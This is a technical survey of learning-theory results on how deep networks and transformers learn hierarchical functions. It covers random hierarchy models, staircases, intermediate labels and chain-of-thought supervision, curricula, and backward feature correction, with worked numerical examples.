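For the synonyms of q, the label is A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. For those of r, it is B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. The learner groups pairs of letters with the same label frequencies, which recovers p, q and r up to their names. It can then rewrite the four letters as two symbols and repeat the procedure.

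In deeper trees the differences in frequency are smaller. The levels are numbered downwards from the label, with the input at level L. When the learner compares two symbols through their possible parents, each parent averages over its own m rules. If the rules are random, the m numbers in each average are nearly unrelated, so each level shrinks the difference by a factor of about √m. At level l, the label frequencies of patches that are not synonyms therefore differ by about m^(−l/2).

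Frequencies estimated from n samples have an error of about 1/√n, so level l takes about m^l samples, up to factors such as the number of different patches. The bottom level needs the most samples, about m^L, and because the counts for the levels form a geometric series, their total is also about m^L. This fits the finding of Cagnetta and colleagues that networks learn the synonyms of all levels at about the same sample size, since a training set large enough for the bottom level is large enough for the rest.

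### A regression at every level

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, turned this argument into a proof. They use a convolutional network with L layers and train it from the input upwards, drawing fresh samples for each layer:

1. The layer joins the vectors that represent the s symbols of a patch and computes random Fourier features, which are cosines and sines of random weighted sums. These weights stay fixed.
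2. Gradient descent fits a linear map from the features of the first patch to the label. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), so the problem is convex.
3. The layer divides its output by the sum of the entries. The result approximates the label frequencies for that patch.
4. The layer then stays fixed and processes every patch in the same way. Its outputs are the symbols that the next layer reads.

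Synonyms get nearly equal outputs, but the outputs of other patches may differ from theirs only slightly, because the signal is weak at the lower levels. The random features in the next layer enlarge these differences. The inner product of the features of two vectors h and h′ is about exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2σ²), where the designer chooses the scale σ.

Suppose the outputs for synonyms are 0.001 apart and all others are 0.1 apart. With σ = 0.02, the inner product is 0.999 for synonyms and about 0.000004 for the rest. The next regression can therefore treat each patch almost like a separate entry in a lookup table. Because every layer restores the separation, the accuracy a layer needs depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the layer above it, and errors do not build up.

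The theorem assumes that the rules make no possible patch much rarer than average, and that the label frequencies of non-synonymous patches differ by at least a suitable factor times m^(−l/2). Ren and colleagues verify the second assumption for random rules chosen so that the first symbol of a patch is uniformly distributed, when m and the vocabulary size V are of order log d and L is at most of order log d/log log d. The number of samples is then m^L up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. The width and the number of steps are polynomial in m^L and the other parameters.

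For m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, the input has eight symbols and m^L is 512. The corresponding figure for a shallow network is m^(s^L) = 8⁸ = 16,777,216, which is the number of possible inputs when there are eight labels and eight symbols at every level. The shallow figure is a conjecture based on experiments and heuristic arguments. The theorem proves only that deep networks succeed.

The 512 leaves out large factors. Multiplying by the number of labels, as in the experiments, gives 4,096. The bound in the proof multiplies 512 by V²m²sL, which is 24,576 here, so the bound exceeds 12 million even before constants and logarithms. For a tree this small, the guarantee is hardly better than seeing every input. With L = 6, the same factors raise m^L from 262,144 to about 13 billion, which is still far below the shallow figure of about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

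### Three conditions for chaining layers

Ren and colleagues draw a general principle from the proof and call it shallow-to-deep chaining. It gives three informal conditions under which training each layer separately is enough to learn a hierarchy.

The bottom layer can learn only if the label correlates with the lower-level parts of the target. Suppose label A can become pp or qq, and label B can become pq or qp, so the label is the parity of the two symbols. Both labels are equally likely whether the first symbol is p or q. All patches then have the same label frequencies, so the first layer cannot distinguish synonyms from other patches.

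The signal must also be clean, in the sense that a lower layer does not fit parts of the target that belong to higher levels. Take the target

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

and a first layer that fits the best quadratic polynomial. On uniform ±1 inputs, the fit is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, as it should be. If each input has mean ½ instead, the coefficients of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ rise to 1¼, and the four other pairs, such as x₁x₃, each get a coefficient of ¼. The layer has used these spurious pairs to imitate the fourth-degree term. Layerwise training freezes the mistake, although higher layers can sometimes correct lower ones when all of them train together.

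In the Random Hierarchy Model, a patch affects the label frequencies only through its hidden symbol, so all synonyms of that symbol give the same information about the label.

Finally, besides fitting the right values, the layer must learn features that later layers can use, a condition Ren and colleagues call weak identifiability. If the layer's only output is the sum x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆, it may fit the lower part of the target perfectly. But when the sum is 1, it does not determine which of the three products is −1, so the next layer cannot compute x₁x₂x₃x₄. Ren and colleagues present the three conditions as sufficient, not as necessary for every kind of hierarchical learning.

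### Hierarchies that hide their parts

Noise stability measures how much a hierarchy obscures its inputs. It is the correlation between the function's outputs before and after each input is replaced, independently with probability 1 − ρ, by a fresh random value.

Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, prove a bound for trees whose parts read separate inputs. Suppose a fraction of at least ε of a part's variance comes from terms of degree 2 or more. If its inputs have correlation ρ before and after the noise, its outputs have correlation at most

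(1 − ε)ρ + ερ²

Applying this at each level shows that the stability falls exponentially with the number of levels.

For the majority of three bits, ε is ¼ and the exact output correlation is ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. If the input correlation is 0.9, the stability is 0.55 for a five-level majority tree with 243 inputs and 0.17 for a ten-level tree with 59,049 inputs. A tree of two-bit parities loses stability much faster because each level squares the correlation. Five levels reduce it from 0.9 to 0.03, and ten levels reduce it to about 10⁻⁴⁷.

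The two trees also differ in how strongly each input correlates with the output. In the majority tree, each level halves this correlation, leaving 1/32 after five levels, which about a thousand samples are enough to detect. In general the correlation is about d^(−0.63), so the number of samples needed is only a modest power of d. In the parity tree, the correlation is exactly zero for every input.

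Li and Mossel combine their bound with a 2022 theorem by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, which limits how well gradient descent can learn functions that are sensitive to noise. The result applies to noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks whose random initialization is symmetric across inputs, once as many irrelevant inputs as relevant ones have been added. When each part correlates with some linear function of its inputs and there are about log d levels, the lower bound on training resources is only polynomial, so it does not rule out efficient learning. When no part has such a correlation, the bound is superpolynomial.

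They also prove a harder limit for agnostic learning, where the labels need not follow any function in the class and the learner need only do nearly as well as the best one. If a hierarchical function such as a majority tree reads an unknown set of d^(1/3) out of d bits, agnostic learning from statistical queries takes at least d raised to a multiple of log d/log log d. The 2026 theorems avoid this limit by assuming that the labels follow the target exactly.

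A function built from nonlinear parts is not always sensitive to noise. Li and Mossel give an example in which each intermediate result is ten times a majority plus a copy of one input. The final output still contains that input, no matter how many levels there are. For intermediate results with more than two values, they need a stronger condition that excludes such hidden copies.

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) reached a similar conclusion with fractals. They build each fractal by replacing a cube with r smaller copies of itself and repeating this on every copy, for L levels. Positive examples lie inside the final set and negative examples lie outside it. A ReLU network of depth 2L + 1 and width 5dr can separate them exactly. If the examples leave no gaps, the width of a fixed-depth network must grow exponentially with L to do the same.

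Whether gradient descent finds the deep solution depends on where the negative examples lie. Suppose there are five levels and the negatives are spread equally over the gaps that open at each level. A classifier that uses only the first level is then right 60% of the time, and each further level adds 10 percentage points. If all the negatives instead lie in the smallest gaps, any classifier that stops before the fifth level is right only half the time.

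Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that, for one fractal distribution, gradient-based training is likely to fail when the examples are concentrated in the fine details. They conjecture that it is also likely to fail for every distribution that shallower networks cannot approximate at all, a precursor to the 2021 conjecture about two-layer networks.

### Hierarchical staircases

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies Boolean targets on d uniform ±1 inputs, where the intermediate results correlate with the label. To define these targets, the paper starts with a set containing the constant 1 and the d single inputs. Each round adds every term of the target's Fourier expansion that is a product of at most k terms already in the set. The target is a hierarchical staircase if repeated rounds collect the whole expansion.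 The number of rounds can grow with d, and the network needs about one layer per round.

Earlier staircase theorems required the target to depend on a fixed number of inputs, or made each term add a single input to an earlier one. Here all d inputs can matter, and with k = 2 the degree can double in every round. The definition also limits how many earlier terms a new one can combine. The target

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d + x₁x₂⋯x_(d/2)

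shows why some such restriction seems necessary. It has leap 1, because every input appears by itself. But the single-input terms give no hint about which half of the inputs forms the long product, so finding it is as hard as learning a parity of d/2 inputs.

The main example is the deep quadratic function. For eight bits, it is 1/√3 times the sum of

- ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)
- (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)
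- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

Each line contributes a third of the variance. The learner has no information about which inputs form pairs or which pairs combine at the next level. With d inputs, there are log₂ d lines and d − 1 terms.

Each layer of the learner forms all products of at most two features, where the features are the original inputs and the terms that the previous layer kept. It then fits a weighted sum of these products to the label. On the eight-bit function, this proceeds as follows:

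| Layer | Features it reads | Products it tests | Terms it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 inputs | 37 | 4 pairs |
| 2 | 8 inputs, 4 pairs | 79 | 4 pairs, 2 products of four |
| 3 | 8 inputs, 4 pairs, 2 products of four | 106 | All 7 terms |

The first layer selects products by coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. All the weights start at zero. The best weight for x₁x₂ is the average of the label times x₁x₂, about 0.289. The corresponding average for x₁x₃ is zero apart from sampling error. The algorithm sets every weight below a threshold, here 0.036, to zero, and the layer passes on only the products with nonzero weights.

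In the second layer, the stored pairs 0.289x₁x₂ and 0.289x₃x₄ multiply to 0.083x₁x₂x₃x₄. The target contains 0.408x₁x₂x₃x₄, so this product gets a weight of about 4.9. The product x₁x₂x₅x₆ gets a weight near zero, and the algorithm discards it.

The term x₁x₂ also appears twice in the second layer, once as a stored feature and once as the product of the inputs x₁ and x₂. If the layer kept both copies, they would generate more copies in later layers and use up the width. Coordinate descent prevents this because the copy it fits first accounts for the whole x₁x₂ term. Almost no error remains for the other copy to fit, so that copy's weight falls below the threshold.

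With d = 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible products of inputs, but because of the selection, no layer has to test more than 8,129.

### A polynomial but large sample bound

Let r be the number of terms in the target, c the size of its smallest nonzero coefficient, and M the number of products of at most k out of d + r features. For a target with average square at most 1, Ren and colleagues prove that the network reaches a root-mean-square error of ε if each layer uses on the order of

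M² / (c^(2k+2) · min(ε²/r, c^(2k+2)))

fresh samples, up to logarithmic factors. The width and running time are polynomial as well. Besides deep quadratic functions, the theorem covers decision trees of depth of order log d in which no input appears twice.

For deep quadratic functions, k is 2, M is about 2d², and c² is 2/(d log₂ d). For a fixed error, the bound is therefore about d¹⁰, up to logarithmic factors. When d is 64, d¹⁰ is about 10¹⁸, only 16 times smaller than the number of possible inputs. The exponent may be this large mainly because the proof controls the combined sampling errors of all M products at once. Estimating a single coefficient of size c takes only about d log d samples.

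### What constant-depth networks cannot fit

Ren, Wang and Lee also prove that networks of fixed depth cannot approximate deep quadratic functions, under certain restrictions. For large enough d, the root-mean-square error of such a network is at least ¼, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Shallow networks may still fit the low-degree terms, as Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture would require.

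The proof replaces each activation by a polynomial:

1. If the weights are moderate, the input to each neuron stays within a narrow range with high probability.
2. On a narrow range, a low-degree polynomial approximates a smooth activation very closely.
3. Stacking layers multiplies the degrees. With a fixed number of layers, the degree of the whole network stays far below √d.
4. On uniform ±1 inputs, a polynomial of degree below √d has no correlation with terms of higher degree, and those terms make up more than half the variance of a deep quadratic function.

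These steps require the width to be polynomial in d. They also require activations that have bounded first and second derivatives and extend smoothly to complex numbers near the real line. These conditions allow tanh, the sigmoid and smooth variants of the ReLU, but not the ReLU itself.

The limit on the weights is stricter. In a network with two hidden layers, each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, must stay below d^(1/4096). Any constant norm satisfies this for large enough d, but a norm of 2 requires d to exceed 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. Standard random initialisations give norms of constant size when neighbouring layers have similar widths.

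Some limit on the weights is indispensable. A single neuron with a cosine activation can compute the parity of all d inputs, because

x₁x₂⋯x_d = cos(½π(d − x₁ − x₂ − … − x_d))

One hidden layer of d − 1 such neurons therefore represents a deep quadratic function exactly, but the weight vector in this formula has length ½π√d, far above the limit. The theorem thus separates shallow networks from deep ones only when the weights are controlled.

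A deep network can meet the same restrictions on weights and activations. Ren, Wang and Lee show how to convert their trained network into one with log₂ d + 3 layers, cosine activations in most layers, and spectral norms of at most about 5. Each neuron then multiplies only two features, so its weights can stay small. The conversion happens after training, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent would find this network directly.

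### The distance from ordinary training

Both results assume information that a practitioner would normally lack. The network for the Random Hierarchy Model is built using the value of s and divides the input into the correct patches from the start. Ren, Dandi and colleagues leave open the case where the shape of the tree is unknown. The staircase learner has to learn its tree, but the designer needs to know k, a bound on the number of terms, and the size of the smallest coefficient to set the width and the threshold.

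One algorithm passes its inputs through fixed random features and solves a convex regression. The other multiplies features explicitly and fits one weight at a time, which amounts to estimating the correlation between each product and the part of the label still unexplained. Neither trains a conventional hidden layer. Both fit every layer to predict the label directly, without regard to the layers above it.

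Coordinate descent and thresholding are essential to the staircase proof. If ordinary gradient descent trained all of a layer's weights together, two copies of x₁x₂ would split the coefficient. Both could then survive the threshold, and the argument that the width stays bounded would fail.

Some evidence suggests that these devices matter more for the proofs than for learning itself. In experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, standard networks trained with SGD on all layers learned the Random Hierarchy Model from roughly the number of samples that the layerwise argument predicts. The fully connected networks did so even though the tree was not built into their architecture.

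## Deep hierarchies learned with intermediate labels

The layerwise methods described so far fail on a tree of two-bit parities because the intermediate results do not correlate with the final label. Including those results as labels in each training example removes this obstacle. For the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄, a learner can then find x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ by testing pairs of inputs, and multiply them to get the final label.

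### Labels built from other labels

Daniely's theorem of January 2026 covers targets with J labels, each +1 or −1, and every training example includes all of them. The labels form a hierarchy. Each first-level label is a polynomial threshold of the input, meaning the sign of a low-degree polynomial, and each higher-level label is a polynomial threshold of labels from lower levels. The learner is not given a label's level or the other labels it depends on.

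The proof needs more than the correct sign. If y is the true value of a label and p is its polynomial, y·p must lie between 1 and B, and must stay there when every value that p reads is off by up to ξ. The theorem uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | Number of labels |
| L | Number of levels in the hierarchy |
| k | Highest degree of the polynomials |
| M | Largest coefficient norm of a polynomial (the root of the sum of its squared coefficients) |
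| B | Largest value of y·p |
| ξ | Error that each polynomial tolerates in the values it reads |
| n | Number of training samples |
| D | Number of layers in the network |
| N | Number of random neurons in each layer |

If the inputs are ±1 and each label depends on at most k inputs or lower labels, the conditions hold with M = 2, B = 3 and ξ = 1/(k·2^((k+2)/2)). For k = 3, ξ is about 0.06.

Unlike most theorems in this field, this one holds for every distribution of inputs, which the extra labels make possible.

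### Sharpening the predictions

The learner is a residual network. Its first layer reads the input and produces J predictions. Each later layer feeds the current predictions into N random neurons and adds weighted sums of the neurons' outputs to the predictions. The neurons' own weights stay fixed. Training fits only the weights of the sums, one layer at a time, with a small penalty on large weights. Each stage is therefore a convex problem on random features. Because the weights of the sums start at zero, layers that have not yet been trained pass the predictions on unchanged.

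The first layer learns the first-level labels, because a weighted sum of enough random neurons approximates any low-degree polynomial of the input. The second level is harder. Suppose three first-level labels are +1, +1 and −1, and the network predicts 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9. All three signs are right. If a second-level label is the majority of the three, its value is +1, but the polynomial for the majority,

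½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) − ½z₁z₂z₃

gives −0.35 on these predictions.

Further layers solve this problem by pushing the predictions towards ±1. Repeatedly applying the polynomial 1.5z − 0.5z³ has this effect, taking 0.1 to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97. The algorithm does not explicitly use this polynomial, but the proof uses it to show that a good correction exists. Since each stage is convex, training finds a correction whose loss is nearly as low or lower. Once all the predictions for one level are within ξ of the true labels, the next layer can learn the next level, and the process repeats.

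The proof guarantees much slower progress than the example suggests. Apart from a small optimisation error, each layer multiplies a label's loss by at most e^(−γ), where

γ = min(1/B, ξ)/32

For labels that depend on three others, this is a reduction of less than 0.2% per layer.

### Depth, width and error

Suppose there are at least as many labels as inputs. The theorem then requires more than

L · (ln(8n/ξ)/γ + 1)

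layers, with the fraction rounded up. This allows one layer to learn each level and the rest to sharpen it. Up to logarithmic factors, the width N is

(M + 1)⁴ · J^(2k) / γ^(2k+4)

and the expected probability of getting at least one label wrong on a new input is at most about D²NJ/n. This error bound comes from counting parameters. The network has about DNJ trained weights, and its sensitivity to them can grow exponentially with depth, which contributes the second factor of D.

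If each label depends on at most k others and k is fixed, M and γ are constants. For a given error, the number of samples then grows as L²J^(2k+1), up to logarithmic factors. For general polynomial thresholds, the guaranteed tolerance ξ shrinks as J grows, and the bounds are much larger. With k = 3 and M fixed, the width bound rises from J⁶ to J²⁶. Daniely says the bounds are probably far from optimal. Even in the easier case, they require thousands of layers per level.

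The setting also has artificial features. The output layer is a fixed orthogonal matrix, the hidden layers have exactly as many dimensions as there are labels, and the loss becomes infinite when a prediction has the wrong sign or exceeds 1 in absolute value. The network is also trained one layer at a time, which is a more basic restriction.

### Hierarchies of polynomial depth

Any circuit of polynomial size fits this framework if the value of every gate is a label. Each gate depends on only a few others, so a circuit with L layers of gates becomes a hierarchy with L levels, and L can be as large as a power of d. According to Daniely, earlier proofs covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute, and nearly all of those functions needed only two layers. Most complexity theorists believe that some polynomial-size circuits have no equivalent of logarithmic depth, but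 nobody has proved it. No efficient learner can go beyond polynomial depth, because its predictor has to run in polynomial time.

An older result qualifies this claim. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that a recurrent network can learn any function computable in polynomial time if the training data include the value of every gate in a circuit for it. A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly to a sequence. Here it computes one gate per step and takes its earlier outputs as input, so its depth comes from repetition. The training sequence also lists the gates in an order in which they can be computed. Daniely's network computes all the levels in a single pass and does not need to be given the order.

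Both results depend on the extra labels. Wies and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing on some of these problems without them.

### The "brain dump" argument

Daniely argues that human teachers supply intermediate labels. People cannot write out how their brains recognise a car, but they can point out wheels, windows and dark areas, and each of these labels reveals a small part of the computation. On this view, language models got an enormous number of labels from the internet, from very simple to very complex, and these labels probably form a hierarchy.

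The "brain dump" model formalises part of this argument. It represents the brain as a circuit with L levels of d gates, where each gate takes input from k gates on the level below. The teacher cannot report individual gates, so it provides q labels for each level. Each label is the majority vote of s gates on that level, where s is odd. The voting gates are chosen at random, as is whether each vote's sign is reversed, and these choices stay the same for all examples.

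If q is well above s²d·log|X|, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, then with high probability the labels form a hierarchy with L levels and degree k. The coefficient norm M is then of order s·dᵏ. With d = 100 gates per level, votes of s = 5 gates and 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, s²d·log|X| is about 170,000 labels per level.

The proof recovers the gates from the labels, which are majority votes of gates. A majority of three random votes has correlation ½ with each vote, and a majority of five has correlation 3/8. The sum of all labels that involve a given gate, taken with suitable signs, is therefore approximately a multiple of that gate's value. A label on the next level is a polynomial threshold of the gates, so it is also a polynomial threshold of the labels that encode them.

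The argument relies heavily on the random choice of votes, which ensures that every gate takes part in many labels and that, for any input, the other votes behave like coin tosses. Human labels are not random in this way, because people label what they have words for and may consistently leave out parts of the computation they are unaware of. If a later level depends on a gate that no label reflects, the proof fails. Daniely leaves more general models of partly self-aware teachers to future work and also proposes testing whether the labels in real data form a hierarchy.

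Real datasets also rarely include every label that applies to an example. A picture labelled "dog" is usually not also labelled "animal". Daniely says that hierarchies are still efficiently learnable from one positive label per example, but it is an open problem whether gradient-based training of a neural network can learn them this way.

### Writing out the steps

Language models often receive intermediate results as written-out reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought. These steps become part of the model's input, so each one can build on those before it.

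Wies and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind, for the parity of d/2 unknown bits out of d. The intermediate labels are the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the final answer. SGD on a wide recurrent network trained with these labels needs only polynomially many samples and updates, because each label is a function of two earlier values. Gradient descent needs exponentially many updates without them. In an experiment with 32-bit inputs, a standard transformer learned nothing from final labels alone in over two million updates, but learned the task easily when the data included the intermediate labels.

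During training, the network reads the correct results of earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing. Afterwards it reads its own results, which may be wrong. The probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the individual steps, each measured with correct inputs. For example, with 1,000 steps that each fail once in 100,000 cases, the final answer is wrong at most 1% of the time.

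That bound covers only the steps included in training. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns to imitate gradient descent on linear regression problems and then continues for more steps than its training data included. If each problem has more examples than unknown coefficients, the model recovers the correct rule when the number of training problems, multiplied by one less than the number of steps shown for each, exceeds the number of coefficients. With fewer examples per problem, the error can grow quadratically or exponentially with the number of steps, and adding steps to the training data can at first increase the error.

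### How a transformer finds the right pair

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyzes a one-layer transformer. At each position in a sequence, the transformer's attention computes a weighted average of other positions, and training adjusts the weights. In the paper's model, each intermediate parity has its own position, and its attention weights depend only on the positions. A fixed function then maps an average of 0 to −1 and an average of ±1 to +1, so a position that attends equally to two ±1 values outputs their product.

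At the start, every position attends equally to all earlier ones. The gradient for an intermediate label depends on the label's correlation with products of two earlier values. This correlation is 1 for the correct pair and zero for every other pair, apart from a sampling error of about 1/√n. The gradient for one attention weight sums about d of these correlations. Even if all the errors have the same sign, their total stays below the signal once n is well above d².

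With d^(2+δ) samples for any fixed δ > 0, a single large gradient step is therefore enough to learn any parity under teacher forcing. The remaining error is at most of order d^(−δ/8), which shrinks slowly as d grows. Ignoring constants, this bound is about 0.4 for d = 1,000 and δ = 1, but an error of that size still leaves the sign correct.

Kim and Suzuki also prove a lower bound for training without the written steps, when the parity involves a fixed fraction of the inputs. If the number of samples is exponential in d and the gradients have exponentially small worst-case errors, no polynomial number of gradient steps is enough. The proved gap is much smaller for a polynomial number of samples. With d¹⁵ samples and gradients of comparable size and precision, training needs more than about d gradient steps without the written steps and one with them. The bound is weaker because different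 parities are slightly correlated on a finite sample, so the gradient can contain more information about the target.

Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spread to all later steps. A second theorem handles this with three modifications:

- Each intermediate result can attend only to lower levels of the parity tree, so errors pass through log₂ k levels instead of k − 1 steps.
- The model also processes random unlabelled inputs. If a level gives nearly the same output for all of them, the model has not learned that level yet, and a filter sets all later results to zero.
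- The algorithm rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after every update.

With these changes, d^(2+δ) samples and log₂ k gradient steps are enough. The loss still compares every intermediate result with its correct value. In experiments with 64-bit inputs and a parity of 32 bits, training on final labels failed completely. Training on the intermediate steps without teacher forcing or the filter also failed to solve the task, but adding either one was enough.

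The model can also learn to answer without writing out the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a transformer with log₂ k layers in log₂ k stages. All the intermediate parities are visible in the first stage. Each later stage hides one more level of the tree, starting from the bottom, so the network has to use the values its earlier layers compute. After training on polynomially many samples, it gives the answer in a single pass. As in Daniely's theorem, the intermediate results have to be supplied only during training, but here the attention mask and fixed gates build the levels of the tree into the network.

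### Easy examples as intermediate labels

Training data can also reveal intermediate results when each example has only one label. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a task with S symbols and k rounds. Each round applies a hidden permutation to the current symbol, then applies a permutation given in the input to the result. The hidden permutations are the same for all examples, and the label is the symbol after the last round.

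About kS log S samples contain enough information to determine the hidden permutations. But a statistical query learner that sees only full k-round examples needs either exponentially many queries in k or exponentially fine precision. Because the input permutations are random, the symbol reached halfway is independent of the final one, so the learner has no correlation between them to detect, much as in a parity.

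The task becomes learnable if the data also include examples with 1, 2, 4, and so on up to k rounds, starting from any round. The transformer has log₂ k + 1 layers. The first layer learns the hidden permutations from one-round examples. The second learns to join two single rounds from two-round examples, the third learns to join two pairs of rounds, and so on. Each stage takes one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the output weights, using about k⁴S⁶ samples. For k = 16 and S = 5, that is about a billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

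Wang and colleagues prove the same sample bound for training on all the lengths at once, with a separate output for each length, rather than in order of difficulty. The layers still learn in order, because until a layer has learned its part, it attends equally to everything and passes on no useful signal, which keeps the gradients of the layers above it close to zero. In an experiment on four rounds, a standard transformer using Adam failed when trained only on four-round examples but succeeded when trained on a mixture of one, two and four rounds.

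This may help explain why ordering the data by difficulty often makes little difference in practice. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested language models on synthetic deductive reasoning and found no consistent advantage of easy-to-hard training over random order with the same training budget. Some easy examples can still be essential. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer trained to traverse a graph, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The transformer learns to move step by step if enough of the training problems need only a few steps, but learning becomes infeasible as the share of these short problems approaches zero.

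Starting with easy problems can also reduce the number of intermediate labels needed. Wies and colleagues left open whether a constant number of intermediate labels is enough to learn parities. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that can ask for feedback on the intermediate states of a T-step computation. Direct imitation needs feedback on a number of states proportional to T. Starting with shorter problems reduces this number to 2^(C√(log T)) for some constant C, which grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

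## Training all layers together

Training all the layers at once, as practitioners usually do, is harder to analyse than layerwise training because each layer's input features are still changing. The error used to update a lower layer also depends on how much the higher layers have fitted so far. But simultaneous training can still correct errors in a lower layer after the higher layers have learned more, which is an advantage over layerwise training.

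### A lower layer that fits too much

Consider the target

y = x₁x₂ + 0.01(x₁x₂)²

with standard Gaussian inputs. The lower layer can compute any quadratic polynomial p(x). The upper layer sees only p, and outputs p + bp² plus a constant. The ideal solution is p = x₁x₂ and b = 0.01.

If the lower layer trains alone, it finds the best quadratic fit to the label:

x₁x₂ + 0.01(x₁² + x₂² − 1)

The terms in brackets are the part of (x₁x₂)² that a quadratic polynomial can fit, and they don't belong to the lower level. If we now freeze the lower layer, the best upper-layer value is b = 0.005, half the correct value, because p already accounts for part of the squared term. The root-mean-square error falls only from 0.020 to 0.014, and training the upper layer longer cannot reduce it further.

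Suppose instead that we train the two layers alternately. With b = 0.005, the lower layer has only half of the squared term left to approximate, so its spurious coefficient falls from 0.01 to 0.005. Training the upper layer then raises b to 0.0075. Ignoring much smaller terms, each further round halves the errors in both coefficients. Simultaneous training can make the same kind of correction continuously.

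### Backward feature correction

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, prove that a variant of SGD makes such corrections at every level of certain deep targets. The first level of each target consists of the squared inputs. At each later level, every neuron squares a weighted sum of outputs from earlier levels, which doubles the degree, so L levels give a polynomial of degree 2^L. The label is the sum of the outputs of levels 2 to L, with those of level ℓ multiplied by a factor α_ℓ. These factors must shrink quickly from one level to the next, a condition Allen-Zhu and Li call the information gap.

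Their toy example has three levels:

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²]

where α is small. The network has the same form as the target, but with more neurons. Its later layers can read several earlier ones, and every trained layer also feeds directly into the output. The layer that fits x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ can go wrong in two ways.

It may fit the right function with the wrong features. For example,

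x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = ⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)²

but the next layer cannot build the rest of the target from the two squares on the right. Extra neurons solve this problem. With random initial weights, they learn many different squares of the form (ax₁² + bx₂²)², and the next layer can combine these to recover x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ separately.

The other danger is that the lower layer overfits to the higher level, as in the quadratic example. For some input distributions, it learns (x₁² + αx₃²)² and (x₂² + αx₄²)² instead of x₁⁴ and x₂⁴, an error of about α. The next layer multiplies its output by α, so it can still fit the higher part of the target to within about α². Subtracting this fit from the label removes most of the signal that distorted the lower layer, so that layer's error falls from about α to about α². Repeating the process makes the error as small as desired.

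A theorem about the general case shows the same pattern. If the first ℓ layers have reached a root-mean-square error of ε, the features at a lower level j are accurate to within about

(α_(ℓ+1) + ε)/α_j

up to a rotation. Suppose three successive levels contribute with factors 1, 0.1 and 0.01. While only the first of them has trained, its features have an error of about 0.1. Training the second level reduces this error to about 0.01, and once the third has trained, only ε limits it.

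### The guarantee and its algorithm

For Gaussian inputs and some mixtures of Gaussians, the network reaches a root-mean-square error of ε with probability at least 0.99. The number of samples, the width and the running time are polynomial in d/ε, but Allen-Zhu and Li do not state the exponents. If the labels only approximately follow a target in the class, the squared error is at most slightly larger than that of the best target.

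A kernel method needs at least on the order of d^(2^(L−1)) samples, which exceeds every fixed power of d when L grows with d. But the theorem requires L to grow more slowly than log log d, which is less than 6 even for d = 10⁸⁰. The levels also have to be very narrow. In the simplified version of the theorem, the second level can have at most d^(1/81) neurons even with the most generous choice of constants, so having two neurons there requires d to be at least 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴.

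The algorithm runs SGD on a fixed training set, with several modifications:

- It starts training each layer only when the loss has fallen below a threshold. Unlike layerwise training, it keeps training all the earlier layers as well.
- Each layer has a wide copy, which makes optimisation easier, and a narrow copy, which passes features upwards. A penalty keeps the two copies consistent.
- A matrix decomposition sets the starting weights of each narrow copy once.
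- The activation is a square that levels off for large values, and the algorithm adds a little random noise to the weight updates.

The designer also needs to know the factors α_ℓ and which levels read which, or to search for them.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove lower bounds for kernels, fixed features and certain two-layer networks. They also argue that layerwise training fails, but they support this with examples and experiments, not a proof. Layerwise training works on at least some deep targets, since the method of Ren, Wang and Lee learns hierarchical staircases.

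### Freezing layers in an image classifier

To test whether lower layers need correction in practice, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In one experiment they first trained only the first nine convolutional layers, which gave an accuracy of 67.3%. They then froze some of these layers and trained all the others together:

| Layers frozen after the first stage | Final accuracy |
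|---|---|
| First 9 | 69.8% |
| First 7 | 72.3% |
| First 5 | 76.2% |
| First 3 | 78.6% |
| First 1 | 79.9% |
| None | 79.3% |

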